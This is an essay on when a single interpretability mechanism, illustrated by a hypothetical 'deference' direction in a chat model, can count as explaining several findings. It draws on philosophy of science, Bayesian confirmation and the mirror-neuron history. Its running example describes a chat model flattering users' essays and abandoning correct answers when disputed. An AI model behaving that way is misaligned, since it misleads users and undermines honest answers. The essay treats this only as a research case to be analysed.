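# When one mechanism is said to explain many findings: standards of evidence for interpretability

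## What it means to say that one mechanism explains many findings

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. Researchers record the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output, and try to work out which of them matter for which behaviour. Most of the resulting claims concern one behaviour at a time, but a few attribute a whole set of behaviours, which other people had already described separately, to a single thing inside the model. This report calls these one-mechanism claims. Such a claim may be a discovery, or it may fit the findings only because the researchers already knew them when they wrote it.

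In a hypothetical case, three research groups publish three odd findings about the same chat model over two years. The model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. It praises an essay more warmly when the user claims to have written it. It hedges less when the user already sounds sure of the answer. A fourth group then publishes a paper reporting a direction inside the model (roughly, a pattern in its internal numbers) that the group labels "deference", and claims that this one direction explains all three findings.

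Philosophers use the term "unification" for explaining several findings with one hypothesis instead of a separate one for each. If deference is a common cause, meaning that it produces all three effects and so makes them vary together, then researchers have one thing to explain instead of three, and a developer has one thing to fix. Mirror neurons appealed to neuroscientists for the same reason.

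### Four claims in one sentence

"One direction explains all three" contains at least four claims, and any of them can fail while others hold.

- The direction is present, meaning active, in each of the three situations.
- The direction helps cause each behaviour.
- The mechanism is the same each time, and not three mechanisms under one label.
- The direction accounts for most of each effect.

Finding a direction in a model is weak evidence that it explains a behaviour. A model that has just processed an angry objection will carry traces of that objection in many places, and most of those traces may have no influence on the answer. Showing that the direction helps cause the behaviour is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the direction accounts for most of it. Suppose the model gives up a correct answer in 40 of every 100 disputes, and in 34 of every 100 once researchers remove the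 direction. On the simplest calculation, the direction accounts for six of the 40 cases, or 15% of the effect. A paper that reports only "removing the direction reduced the behaviour" leaves readers to imagine a much larger share.

Sameness is the easiest of the four to assume without noticing. The group may have looked for its direction separately in each situation and found three directions that are similar but not the same. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Or there may be a single direction that later parts of the model use differently each time, in the dispute as a sign of hostility and in the essay case as a sign that the author is present. The word "deference" could then be applied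 to both uses, but it wouldn't explain either of them.

Some of the trouble comes from the word "mechanism". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes a narrow technical use of "mechanistic", which requires a causal claim, from a broad use, which covers any description of a model's internals. A paper that is mechanistic in the broad sense may have shown only that something is present in the model.

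A stricter use than either requires the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate this with induction heads, a well-known finding in the field. These components let a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", some of them search for an earlier "A", others attend to whatever followed it, and the model predicts "B". A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the input as a repeating pair, and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict another.

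### Terms for what happens inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, which may have several thousand entries. These numbers are called **activations**. They depend on the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

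A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A **direction** is a pattern in that space which researchers take to stand for a concept or trait. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a direction of length one, the product *h·v* measures how strongly the direction is active.

A **feature** is a direction that an automatic method has found and someone has then interpreted. The common method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations using only a few directions at a time from a large set. Researchers adopted it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the method assumes concepts combine by addition and few are active at once. They add that its features still need resource-intensive causal checks.

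A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether the user sounds sure, from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

**Ablation** means removing a component or direction to see which behaviours change. To ablate a direction, researchers replace the activations *h* with *h* − (*h·v*)*v*, where *v* is the unit vector in that direction. This removes only the part of *h* that lies along *v*.

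In **steering**, researchers instead add the direction, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and see which behaviours appear. If the model starts effusively praising essays that nobody has claimed to have written, the direction can produce flattery, but this does not show whether it does so in ordinary use.

**Patching** means copying activations from one run of the model into another to find what carries an effect. For example, a researcher can run the model once with a confident user and once with a timid one, then copy the activations at a single layer and token from the confident run into the timid one. If the hedging disappears from the answer, the copied activations carry at least part of the difference between the two runs.

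### Where the phrase "just-so story" comes from

Suppose the fourth group has done none of this beyond a probe, and argues mainly that deference would explain everything. Biologists disparagingly call such an argument a just-so story, meaning an explanation that fits what is already known but that nobody has put to a test it could fail.

The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), a book of children's tales in which elephants have trunks because a crocodile once pulled a young elephant's nose out of shape. Writers often credit the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould with turning the title into an insult, as the behavioural biologist John Alcock did around 2000 in a hostile essay on Gould for Boston Review. But *Just-So Stories*, a short history by Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education, gives examples from decades earlier. Lancelot Hogben used the insult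 in 1918 against Lamarck, whose theory that animals pass on characteristics acquired in life roughly matches Kipling's elephant story. Earnest Hooton used it in 1935 against colleagues who had given the tarsier, a small primate, a central role in human ancestry. Branch dates Gould's first use to 1977. He also doubts that anyone should use the phrase, because a critic can say that a hypothesis lacks evidence without implying that its proponents write fiction.

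In 1978 Gould criticized David Barash's explanation of why male mountain bluebirds attack rivals near the nest more fiercely before the eggs are laid than after. Barash reasoned that aggression has drawbacks, and that it helps a male only while he can still lose his chance of fatherhood. Gould allowed that this might well be true, but he objected to asserting it on little more than its consistency with natural selection.

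Gould and Lewontin (1979) made the famous version of the attack a year later, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They accused evolutionary biologists of breaking an organism into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each. Spandrels are the curved areas left over where arches meet. Under the dome of St Mark's in Venice, the arches came first and artists then filled the spandrels with mosaics, which suit the space so well that a visitor might think the arches were built for them. Likewise, a trait can be useful now without having evolved for that use.

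Although Gould and Lewontin objected to many small stories and the fourth group offers one big one about deference, the small stories all relied on a single cause, natural selection, and no observation seemed able to count against it. When a trait fitted its supposed purpose, biologists credited selection. When it fitted badly, Gould and Lewontin complained, biologists blamed a trade-off between competing demands, which was also the result of selection. A one-mechanism claim about a language model can become just as hard to refute. If the model defers, proponents can credit the deference direction, and if it doesn't, they can say that some other direction outweighed deference.

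### The biologists' reply

In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr conceded that the attack on unsupported explanations was fully justified. But he denied that it undermined the method, because biologists can test most adaptive hypotheses. For example, to test the claim that competition drove apart the beak sizes of two finch species on a Galápagos island, they can compare beak size with the size of the seeds each species prefers, look at islands with other combinations of species, and compare the food supply with the number of birds.

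His best example is that unrelated fleas living on the same kind of host tend to evolve similar bristles and spines, apparently fitted to the host's hair. According to the flea specialist whom Mayr quotes, the association is so close that an expert can glance at a newly found flea and correctly describe features of its host. Nobody used the new flea to build the hypothesis, so this is a novel prediction rather than accommodation, which means fitting a hypothesis to findings already in hand.

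Gould and Lewontin also mocked the habit of trying a second adaptive explanation when the first one fails. Mayr replied that every science works this way. Researchers studying bird navigation, for example, considered the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn without being criticized for it.

Other biologists took the same view. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, called "storytelling" an unkind word for generating hypotheses. He admitted that in the 1970s sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, had proposed explanations faster than they tested them, but he thought that many of those explanations had since proved correct. Alcock's essay in Boston Review gives an example. The male redback spider somersaults into the female's jaws while mating, and she often eats him. Gould had dismissed the idea that such suicide could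 be adaptive. Maydianne Andrade ran a test that could have shown it was not, and found that a male whom the female eats fertilises more of her eggs than one who survives, partly because a fed female is slower to mate again.

So an adaptive story is a fault only if it is never tested. I think this reply works for particular hypotheses but is weaker as a defence of the general habit. Mayr held that nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance, and that biologists should therefore exhaust the adaptive explanations before accepting chance. That may be a sensible order in which to work, but it is one-sided as a rule of evidence, because biologists can reject particular adaptive explanations but hardly ever the assumption that the trait is an adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* makes the general point that how well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on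 which rivals it is compared with, and that comparing an adaptive hypothesis only with other adaptive hypotheses is a weak test.

The same entry describes a scheme by Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober that carries over to language models almost unchanged. They distinguish the claims that natural selection played some role in a trait's evolution, that it was an important cause, and that it is a sufficient explanation. To test sufficiency, they compare a model containing only selection with a model that adds other influences, such as random drift or limits on how an organism can develop. The selection-only model has to match the measurements quantitatively and across individuals, not just get the general tendency right. This standard is demanding, and when Orzack and Sober searched the literature, they found only four analyses that contained the necessary assessments. The comparison is also difficult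 because a more complicated model usually fits the data better whether or not it is closer to the truth.

Under this scheme, the deference direction, with its six cases in forty, played some role in the model's giving in but was clearly not sufficient.

### The charge against language-model research

Naomi Saphra brought the phrase into the study of language models in 2023 with *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. She criticised research that examines only the finished model and ignores how training produced it. Her opening example is the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was honoured to have the guest. That belief fit what they saw, and only the cuckoo's evolutionary history shows that the host is being tricked.

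Saphra argued that researchers often find something interpretable in a trained network, such as a neuron that responds to one kind of word, and assume that the network relies on it. As in evolution, the pattern may instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have been useful only early in training. It may also be a side effect that never did anything, like much of our DNA. Interventions such as ablation help, but Saphra did not think they settle the matter, because they push the network into states that never occur in normal use, which can produce patterns that look interpretable but are artefacts.

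Her main example concerns grammar. Researchers had found that when two words are close together in a sentence's syntax tree, the diagram of its grammatical structure, a language model's internal representations of them are close too. This could mean that the model organises sentences by grammar, but words that are close in the tree also tend to occur together, so a model that tracked only co-occurrence might show the same pattern. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", for example, "football" and "match" are neighbours in the tree and often appear together in print, and neither is true of "uncle" and "football". It is hard to tell the two explanations apart by studying only the finished model. Training gives better evidence. Models learn local relations first, and then learn long-distance ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases, as one would expect if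 they really do work hierarchically.

Saphra nearly made this mistake herself. She and her co-authors repeatedly trained text classifiers from different random starting points, and found that the trained models fell into clusters that generalised differently to new data. They suspected that each training run had become stuck in one of several basins, regions of possible settings that further training does not leave. But one cluster might instead have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the better cluster. To test this, they looked at checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supported the basin explanation. Some other models did move to the better cluster, so the slower-run explanation was partly right.

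The remedy she proposed is simple: run the same analysis on several checkpoints and not just the last. She named open collections of models, among them Pythia and MultiBERTs, that make this cheap. She did not claim that it replaces experiment. Causal claims still need interventions, just as a biologist who studies antibiotic resistance has to expose bacteria to antibiotics. And some simple claims need no history, for instance that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present. In the terms used above, these are claims of presence. (Even to ancient humans, Saphra's essay in The Gradient remarks, many organs had an obvious purpose: eyes see, hearts pump blood, "and brains are refrigerators".)

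For the deference paper, checkpoints would offer a test that the fourth group could fail. If the model was already flattering authors long before the direction took shape, the direction cannot have caused the early flattery, and the group would have to argue that a new mechanism later took over an old behaviour. If all three oddities appeared together with the direction, the group's case would improve, but only to a limited extent, because many things change at once while a model trains. A general improvement in following a conversation could produce both the direction and the three oddities.

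## When explaining many findings at once counts as evidence

Suppose the deference paper has no checkpoints to offer and relies instead on the breadth of its claim that one direction explains three findings. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether such breadth is a reason to believe a hypothesis or only makes it more appealing.

William Whewell, a Victorian historian and philosopher of science, thought that explaining different kinds of facts at once was the best reason there could be to believe a hypothesis. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840) he described the "consilience of inductions", in which a hypothesis devised for one class of facts also explains a different class. His main example was Newton's theory of gravitation. The inverse-square law that explained the third of Kepler's laws of planetary motion also explained the first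 two, and Newton's mechanics later explained irregularities in the Moon's path and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence", Whewell wrote, and he claimed that consilience had never favoured a false theory. Niiniluoto (2016), in *Unification and Confirmation*, calls that claim an exaggeration, because relativity and quantum theory showed that even Newton's theory is at best approximately true.

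To meet Whewell's standard, a hypothesis that people had adjusted to fit one class of facts had to then match another class that nobody had in mind at the time. The fourth group knew about all three oddities before it looked for a direction, so its claim would not qualify.

Later philosophers used unification to say what an explanation is. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without further explanation. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counts patterns of argument instead of facts. On his view, we understand the world better when we can derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns, as Darwinians do when they reason from natural selection to shrunken organs, fossils and similarities of anatomy. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that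 they restrict what can be derived with them. Otherwise the best explanation of everything would be that God wants it and that whatever God wants happens, an example Niiniluoto discusses.

Gijsbers (2007), in *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary Nor Sufficient for Explanation*, argues that the whole approach fails. Kitcher's criterion allows every statement to explain itself, and neither his theory nor the rival theory of Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert can account for asymmetry. In the standard example, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, although a surveyor can calculate either from the other. A theory based only on how economically the calculations fit together has trouble distinguishing the explanation from the reverse calculation. An explanation also doesn't have to unify anything, since a cracked pipe can fully explain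 one wet carpet.

Asymmetry is a concern for the deference paper because a direction that only reflected a decision made elsewhere in the model would summarise all three findings without explaining any of them.

### Shared mathematics without a shared mechanism

Cognitive scientists have faced a related problem with Bayesian models of the mind, which treat perception, learning or movement as the updating of probabilities in response to new information. Researchers have applied these models to many topics, including causal reasoning, language, visual illusions and psychosis, and enthusiasts often take this range as a sign that the models explain a lot.

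Colombo and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation*, test the idea on the best-studied case, how people combine information from two senses. Suppose someone judges an object's height by sight and by touch, and both estimates are noisy. The best combined estimate weights each by its reliability, defined as one divided by its variance. If the visual estimate has a variance of 1 and the tactile estimate a variance of 4, vision should get 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, lower than with either sense alone. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks measured how precisely people judged height with each sense separately. From these measurements they calculated how precisely people should judge it with both, and people came very close to that figure. When Ernst and Banks made the visual display noisier, people relied more on touch.

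Researchers have fitted the same type of model to other sensory tasks, to movement and to social behaviour. But Colombo and Hartmann argue that the common element in these cases is the mathematics. The equations specify a problem the brain has to solve and the properties of a good solution, but not which parts of the brain solve it or how. Quite different circuits can carry out two tasks that fit the same equation. Colombo and Hartmann still see value in the unification, since it can suggest where to look for a mechanism and help researchers choose between rival proposed mechanisms.

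Interpretability researchers face the same gap, because they can fit a direction to almost any behaviour that varies from one input to the next.

### Myrvold's formula

Asking whether a hypothesis explains the evidence is different from asking whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold used Bayesian probability to study the second question. A Bayesian gives a hypothesis *h* a probability, called the prior, before seeing the evidence *e*. The evidence then raises or lowers that probability according to how likely *e* would be if *h* were true.

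Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, begins by measuring how much information one statement gives about another:

I(x; y) = log₂ [ P(x|y) / P(x) ]

Here P(x|y) is the probability of *x* once we know *y*. If learning *y* doubles the probability of *x*, the measure is 1 bit. If *y* is irrelevant to *x*, it is zero, and if *y* makes *x* less likely, it is negative. The same measure works for evidence and hypotheses, so I(h; e) is the support that *e* gives to *h*. For two pieces of evidence, Bayes' theorem then yields

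I(h; e₁ and e₂) = I(h; e₁) + I(h; e₂) + [ I(e₁; e₂ | h) − I(e₁; e₂) ]

The first two terms measure the support that each finding gives *h* on its own. The bracket is the part due to unification. It compares how informative the findings are about each other if *h* is true with how informative they are when we leave open whether *h* is true. It is positive when *h* makes two apparently unrelated findings informative about each other. The formula holds for any prior probabilities and doesn't require assuming that nature is simple.

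Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, uses coin flips to show how two findings can jointly support a hypothesis that neither supports alone. Suppose someone shows you two lists of ten flips, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. Either both lists report the same series of flips of one fair coin, or each reports flips of a different fair coin. Neither list alone helps you decide, because any particular series of ten has a probability of 1 in 1,024 on both hypotheses. But the probability of getting both lists is 1 in 1,024 if there was one coin and 1 in 1,048,576 if there were two. The match therefore favours the single coin by a factor of 1,024, and all of that support comes from the connection this hypothesis makes between the lists.

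Myrvold's historical example is the choice between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sky, and about every 2.14 years it appears to stop and move backwards for a while. If the Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, the backward motion happens when the Earth overtakes Mars, so an astronomer can calculate the second number from the first. In the simplest Earth-centred system, Mars rides on a small circle whose centre moves along a larger one, and the small circle can turn at any speed, so the first number gives little or no information about the second. The same argument applies to the other planets. Thomas Kuhn had argued that the choice between the full systems was initially a matter of taste, since both used more than thirty circles and neither was more accurate. On Myrvold's analysis, astronomers also had evidence to guide the choice.

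A claim that one mechanism explains several findings about a language model could have this kind of support. If researchers could use the strength of the deference direction during disputes to calculate how much extra praise an essay receives when the user claims it as their own, each finding would give information about the other, as the two numbers for Mars do. A paper that reports only that the direction is active in both situations is closer to the simplest Earth-centred system, which has a separate adjustable speed for each planet.

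### Why a common origin adds no support of its own

Myrvold denies that a common origin adds anything beyond the bracket, although people tend to think the single-coin hypothesis is better because it gives the two lists one. For example, a third hypothesis is that two fair coins produced the lists and happened to land the same way every time. Under this hypothesis, each list also perfectly predicts the other, so the evidence multiplies its probability by the same factor as the single-coin hypothesis's. It remains a bad hypothesis because it started out 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, and the evidence only makes the two equally probable.

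Ptolemy's actual system resembles this third hypothesis. He knew that the planets' small circles were synchronized with the Sun's motion, and he built that relation in without explaining it. His system therefore gets the same boost as Copernicus's, but a reasonable person who had not seen the data would have thought such a relation unlikely.

Marc Lange objected to this treatment in a 2004 reply. Einstein proposed that light is quantized, meaning that it comes in discrete packets, which tied together several apparently unrelated facts about light. Lange imagined a rival hypothesis on which light is not quantized but behaves, by sheer coincidence, as if it were. Both hypotheses make the facts informative about each other, yet Lange held that the facts support Einstein's more because it really explains them. Myrvold answers that this confuses how much the evidence raises a hypothesis's probability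 with how high that probability ends up. The coincidence hypothesis ends up less probable because it started less probable. Anyone who wants to count explanation as additional support has to say why people should depart from the probability calculus. The best available reason is that people are bad at estimating likelihoods and may do better by asking which explanation is best. Myrvold accepts this as a rule of thumb, to be dropped when it conflicts with the calculation.

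Lange's other objection concerns a common cause that leaves the findings uninformative about each other. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard, 2018) develops it with a medical example. Jones has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash across the face. Lupus causes both. Alternatively, Jones may have both flu, which in the example causes the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, which causes the rash. If a doctor assumes that Jones has lupus, learning about the rash gives no further information about the pleuritis, because lupus already accounts for each. The same is true if the doctor assumes that Jones has the other two diseases. The two hypotheses therefore score equally on the unification term, yet most people would prefer lupus.

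Blanchard argues that in such cases unification matters because it affects the prior probability. Suppose that each of the three diseases affects one person in 1,000 and that they occur independently. The probability that Jones has lupus is then 1 in 1,000, and the probability that he has both of the others is one in a million. Lupus is 1,000 times as probable before the symptoms are considered, and remains so afterwards if it produces each symptom as reliably as the rival disease for that symptom does. Blanchard calls the relevant quantity explanatory coherence. The explanations of the rash and the pleuritis support each other, and in the lupus case they are the same explanation.

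The two philosophers hardly disagree about the final probabilities. Myrvold also treats Lange's medical case as a question about how common the diseases are, but he refuses to draw a general preference for common origins from it. If lupus affected one person in a million and each of the other two diseases affected one in 100, then 100 times as many people would have the pair as would have lupus, and the doctor should favor the pair. Blanchard accepts this and agrees that his account doesn't help Lange with coincidences.

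The medical case is relevant to language models because separate causes may be common there too. Human raters who like agreement could teach a chat model to give way in disputes, and training text in which people are polite to authors could teach it to praise essays. If both influences were probably at work in almost any chat model, then assuming two causes instead of one would make an explanation only slightly less plausible, and "one direction is simpler than two habits" would be a weak argument.

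### How a common cause makes findings vary together

The lupus case involves one patient. Across many patients, lupus does make the two symptoms informative about each other, because people with it tend to have both symptoms and people without it tend to have neither. Myrvold uses this to show how common-cause hypotheses fit his formula. If we know only that two effects share a cause, which is present in some cases and absent in others, we expect the effects to occur together. Once we know whether the cause is present in a particular case, one effect is irrelevant to the other.

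Let *p* be the share of cases in which the cause is present. Let the first effect appear with probability *a₁* when the cause is present and *a₀* when it is absent, and define *b₁* and *b₀* in the same way for the second effect. The covariance of the effects, which is the probability of seeing both minus what it would be if they were independent, is

p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

This is zero if the cause makes no difference to one of the effects, or if the cause never varies (*p* is 0 or 1).

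In a made-up example, a shared mechanism is strong in half of all language models and weak in the other half. Each of two findings appears with probability 0.9 where the mechanism is strong and 0.1 where it is weak. Under the rival hypothesis, the findings have separate causes, and each appears independently with probability 0.5. Each finding appears in half of all models under both hypotheses, so neither finding alone favours one hypothesis, and any difference comes from the unification term.

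| Result in one model | Probability if the mechanism is shared | Probability if the causes are separate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both findings | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| Only the first | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Only the second | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Neither finding | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.64 |

The 0.41 in the top row is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. Seeing both findings in one model therefore favours the shared mechanism by a factor of only 1.64, which should raise its probability from 50% to 62% for someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely. On the same assumptions, the deference paper's three findings in one chat model favour a shared mechanism by a factor of 2.92. That is still weak evidence, and it is weaker if the group chose the three findings because they fitted the mechanism.

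Ten independent models are much more informative. If the two findings are always both present or both absent, each model contributes a factor of 1.64, and the ten factors multiply to about 141. The person who began at even odds should then be more than 99% confident in a shared cause. Exceptions weaken the evidence quickly, because a model with only one of the findings contributes a factor of 0.36. With one exception in ten, the combined factor drops to 31. With three it is about 1.5, and with four the evidence favours separate causes by about three to one.

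The calculation assumes that separate causes would produce each finding half the time. In practice nobody knows the rate in advance, and this matters if all ten models show both findings. Two separate causes that each operate in nearly every model would make that result just as likely as a shared mechanism would. To rule them out, researchers need some models with both findings and some with neither. If a survey finds that every chat model flatters authors and gives way in disputes, it establishes that both habits are common, but researchers can't learn from it whether the habits are connected, because the models don't vary in either one.

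### Why related models count for fewer than ten

Multiplying ten factors of 1.64 is correct only if the models are independent, a simplifying assumption Myrvold also makes in his derivation. Ten copies of one model would count once, for a factor of 1.64. Ten models adapted from two base models, all keeping both habits or the lack of them, would count about twice, for a factor of 2.7. Real models fall somewhere between copies and independent models, because developers start from one another's published weights, train on overlapping web text, and use text generated by other models.

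Shared ancestry can also explain the pattern. Siblings usually have the same surname and often have the same eye colour, so surname and eye colour will be correlated in a sample drawn from a few large families, although neither affects the other. In the same way, one company's training data might contain both a lot of flattery and a lot of giving way, for unrelated reasons, and every model trained on that data would show both. Comparing ten such models with ten from a company whose data contained neither would provide only two observations, one for each company, so it would be much weaker evidence for a deference mechanism than it appears.

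A careful group would therefore count model families instead of individual models, or check whether the findings vary with the strength of the mechanism within a family, whose members share an ancestry. The second comparison helps only if those members differ in how strong the mechanism is.

### How surprising it is that a unifying story exists

Some unifying stories are easy to construct whether or not they are true. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025), in *Unification and Surprise*, think that Myrvold's account misses this because it considers only what a theory implies about its subject, not the discovery that a unified theory could be found at all. They think this discovery is itself evidence, provided that people had good grounds for expecting no such theory.

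Their central calculation is short. Let *p* be the prior probability that the true theory is a unified one, and let *q* be the probability that some unified theory would fit the available data even if the true theory is not unified. Then finding a unified theory that fits changes *p* to

p / [ p + (1 − p)q ]

They apply this to grand unified theories in physics, which treat three of the fundamental forces as aspects of a single force. Such a theory requires the known particles to fit into particular symmetrical groups, and they do. The chance of that happening without grand unification is roughly 3%. A physicist who gave grand unification a prior probability of 3% should raise it to about 49% on learning that the particles fit. If the fit had been certain even without grand unification, the probability would have stayed at 3%.

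Conspiracy theories are at the other extreme. Believers cite the enormous number of events they unify as a point in their favour. But the methods for building them are flexible enough to connect almost any set of events, so *q* is close to 1 and success is not evidence for the theory. A more respectable example is the spread of the Indo-European languages. One theory linked it to the expansion of farming from Anatolia, another to horse riding on the Eurasian steppe around 3000 BC. Each joined the languages to a major cultural change in a single account. Castellani and colleagues note that genetic studies have since made both theories more doubtful. They argue that linguists had reason to be wary earlier, because the evidence was loose enough for a diligent scholar to produce some unified account. The existence of two incompatible accounts supports their argument.

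The argument works only for reasoners who discover which theories fit the existing data as they go along. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would know this from the start and so could not be surprised to find a theory that fits. All scientists make such discoveries, however, and the question about *q* seems the right one to put to the fourth group. The group could try many directions, and it chose the word "deference" after seeing what the direction did. Suppose that the prior probability of a single mechanism is 10%. If a search like this would find a plausible unifying direction only one time in 20 when no such mechanism exists, finding one raises the probability to 69%. If it would do so nine times in ten, the probability rises to 11%. The group could estimate which rate is closer to the truth by running the same search on sets of three behaviours that nobody thinks are related.

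## Unifying explanations in neuroscience: mirror neurons, serotonin and dopamine

Neuroscientists proposed some unifying explanations long enough ago that others have had time to test them. In the 2000s, many hoped that one type of brain cell, the mirror neuron, would explain how people imitate, understand and sympathise with each other. Psychiatrists had long attributed depression to a shortage of the chemical serotonin. A third proposal, that dopamine-releasing brain cells signal errors in an animal's predictions of reward, was narrower and has lasted better than the other two.

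### Mirror neurons and the "unifying framework"

In the summer of 1991, researchers at the University of Parma were recording single neurons in a part of the macaque brain that plans hand movements. They already knew that some of these neurons fired when a monkey picked something up. According to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), neurons that had fired when the monkey grasped something also fired when Vittorio Gallese picked up the objects to show them to the monkey before the experiment. Gallese, his adviser Giacomo Rizzolatti and their colleagues described the cells in 1992 and named them mirror neurons in 1996.

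*Mirror neurons 30 years later* (Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues, 2022) recounts their strict definition. A mirror neuron had to fire both when the monkey acted in the dark, where it could not see its own hand, and when it watched someone else act, but not when it saw an object or a tool. The performed and observed actions matched exactly in about 30% of the cells and more loosely in the rest. In an exact match, a neuron that fired when the monkey used a precision grip also fired when the monkey saw one.

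In *Mirror Neurons and Imitation Learning as the Driving Force*, Ramachandran (2000) predicted that mirror neurons "will do for psychology what DNA did for biology" by providing a unifying framework. The essay used them to explain how people read intentions, feel empathy, learn by imitation and came to have language. It also used them to explain why sophisticated tools and art seem to have spread suddenly about 40,000 years ago, and suggested in parentheses that losing them might explain autism.

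Ramachandran called the evolutionary conjectures purely speculative and pointed out that monkeys have mirror neurons but not human culture, so the cells could not be sufficient for it. But the theory was easy to defend against objections. For example, if mirror neurons only helped inventions spread, they would not explain why so many appeared at about the same time. Ramachandran had three answers: perhaps the inventions did not appear together, perhaps each one sped up the next, or perhaps a genetic change had improved the mirror system. The theory was therefore compatible with either a sudden burst of inventions or a gradual accumulation in the archaeological record.

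The claim about autism was easier to test. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a rhythm called the mu wave, which disappears when people move their hands. Ramachandran's group had found that it also disappears when people watch someone else's hand move, and attributed this to mirror neurons. The essay predicted that autistic children would lose the rhythm when they moved their own hands but not when they watched another person move theirs. The supporting data at that point were preliminary and came from one child.

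Other researchers soon extended the idea. Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, used brain imaging to argue that the mirror neuron system represents why someone is acting as well as what they are doing. Taylor (2016), in *Mirror Neurons After a Quarter Century*, lists popular applications to psychotherapy, international diplomacy, music lessons and art. Some enthusiasts treated this breadth as evidence in itself, much as Whewell would have. Scientific American's *A Revealing Reflection* reported that some considered mirror neurons the biggest recent discovery in neuroscience because of their explanatory power.

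Heyes (2010), in *Mesmerising mirror neurons*, suggests that mirror neurons were attractive partly because they seemed like atoms. Neuroscientists usually treat other remarkable neurons, such as those that fire when a rat is in a particular place, as components of a larger system, and as needing explanation themselves. With mirror neurons, it was tempting to treat their mere existence as the explanation.

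Much of the later research also did not record mirror neurons directly, as the original studies had. Bonini and colleagues examined 1,678 articles that cite the five most-cited papers on monkey mirror neurons. Only 8% reported work on animals, while 32% were theoretical or review articles. Most of the rest studied people with indirect methods such as brain scans, and only one study had recorded single neurons in people while they performed and watched actions. Researchers who wrote about the human mirror system generally meant brain regions that also contain many other neurons.

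### How each claim fared

In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed a decade of research on the main claims. Both have long criticized the more ambitious claims, but not all of their conclusions are negative.

Of the abilities attributed to mirror neurons, imitation has the best support. Studies of patients with brain damage, brain-stimulation experiments and imaging all indicate that mirror-neuron areas help cause people to copy body movements, in the narrow sense of how body parts move relative to each other. According to Taylor, even Gregory Hickok, probably the best-known critic, accepts some role in imitation, since something in the brain has to turn an observed action into muscle commands. However, adult macaques have mirror neurons and do not mimic, so the cells alone cannot explain imitation.

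Heyes and Catmur found compelling evidence that the brain's motor system helps people tell speech sounds apart in noisy conditions, but could not say whether mirror neurons have a specific causal role. Hickok had already ruled out the stronger claim that a single mechanism underlies both producing and understanding speech. Damage to such a mechanism should impair both abilities, but Hickok's 2009 critique collected studies in which damage to the areas that produce speech left comprehension intact.

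The central claim was that mirror neurons give an observer "action understanding". Evidence from patients, brain stimulation and imaging that compares fine patterns of activity indicates that mirror-neuron areas contribute to low-level tasks, such as distinguishing types of grip. Heyes and Catmur concluded that these areas do not contribute to high-level interpretation, such as inferring what the observed person intends.

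Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, tried to separate identifying an action from identifying the intention behind it. People watched hand actions and did one or the other while magnetic pulses disrupted a mirror-neuron region at the front of the left hemisphere. The effect on judging intentions depended on how much the pulses disrupted the identification of actions, as would be expected if people must first recognise an action and then work out the intention using other brain regions. In brain scans, the researchers found no independent response to intentions in mirror-neuron regions, but found responses in areas that people use to think about other minds.

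The term "action understanding" was part of the trouble. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, complained that nobody had clearly defined it. Researchers had used it for seeing an action, identifying its goal and working out the actor's intention in a particular context. These are separate abilities, but because they share a name, evidence for the first can look like evidence for the third.

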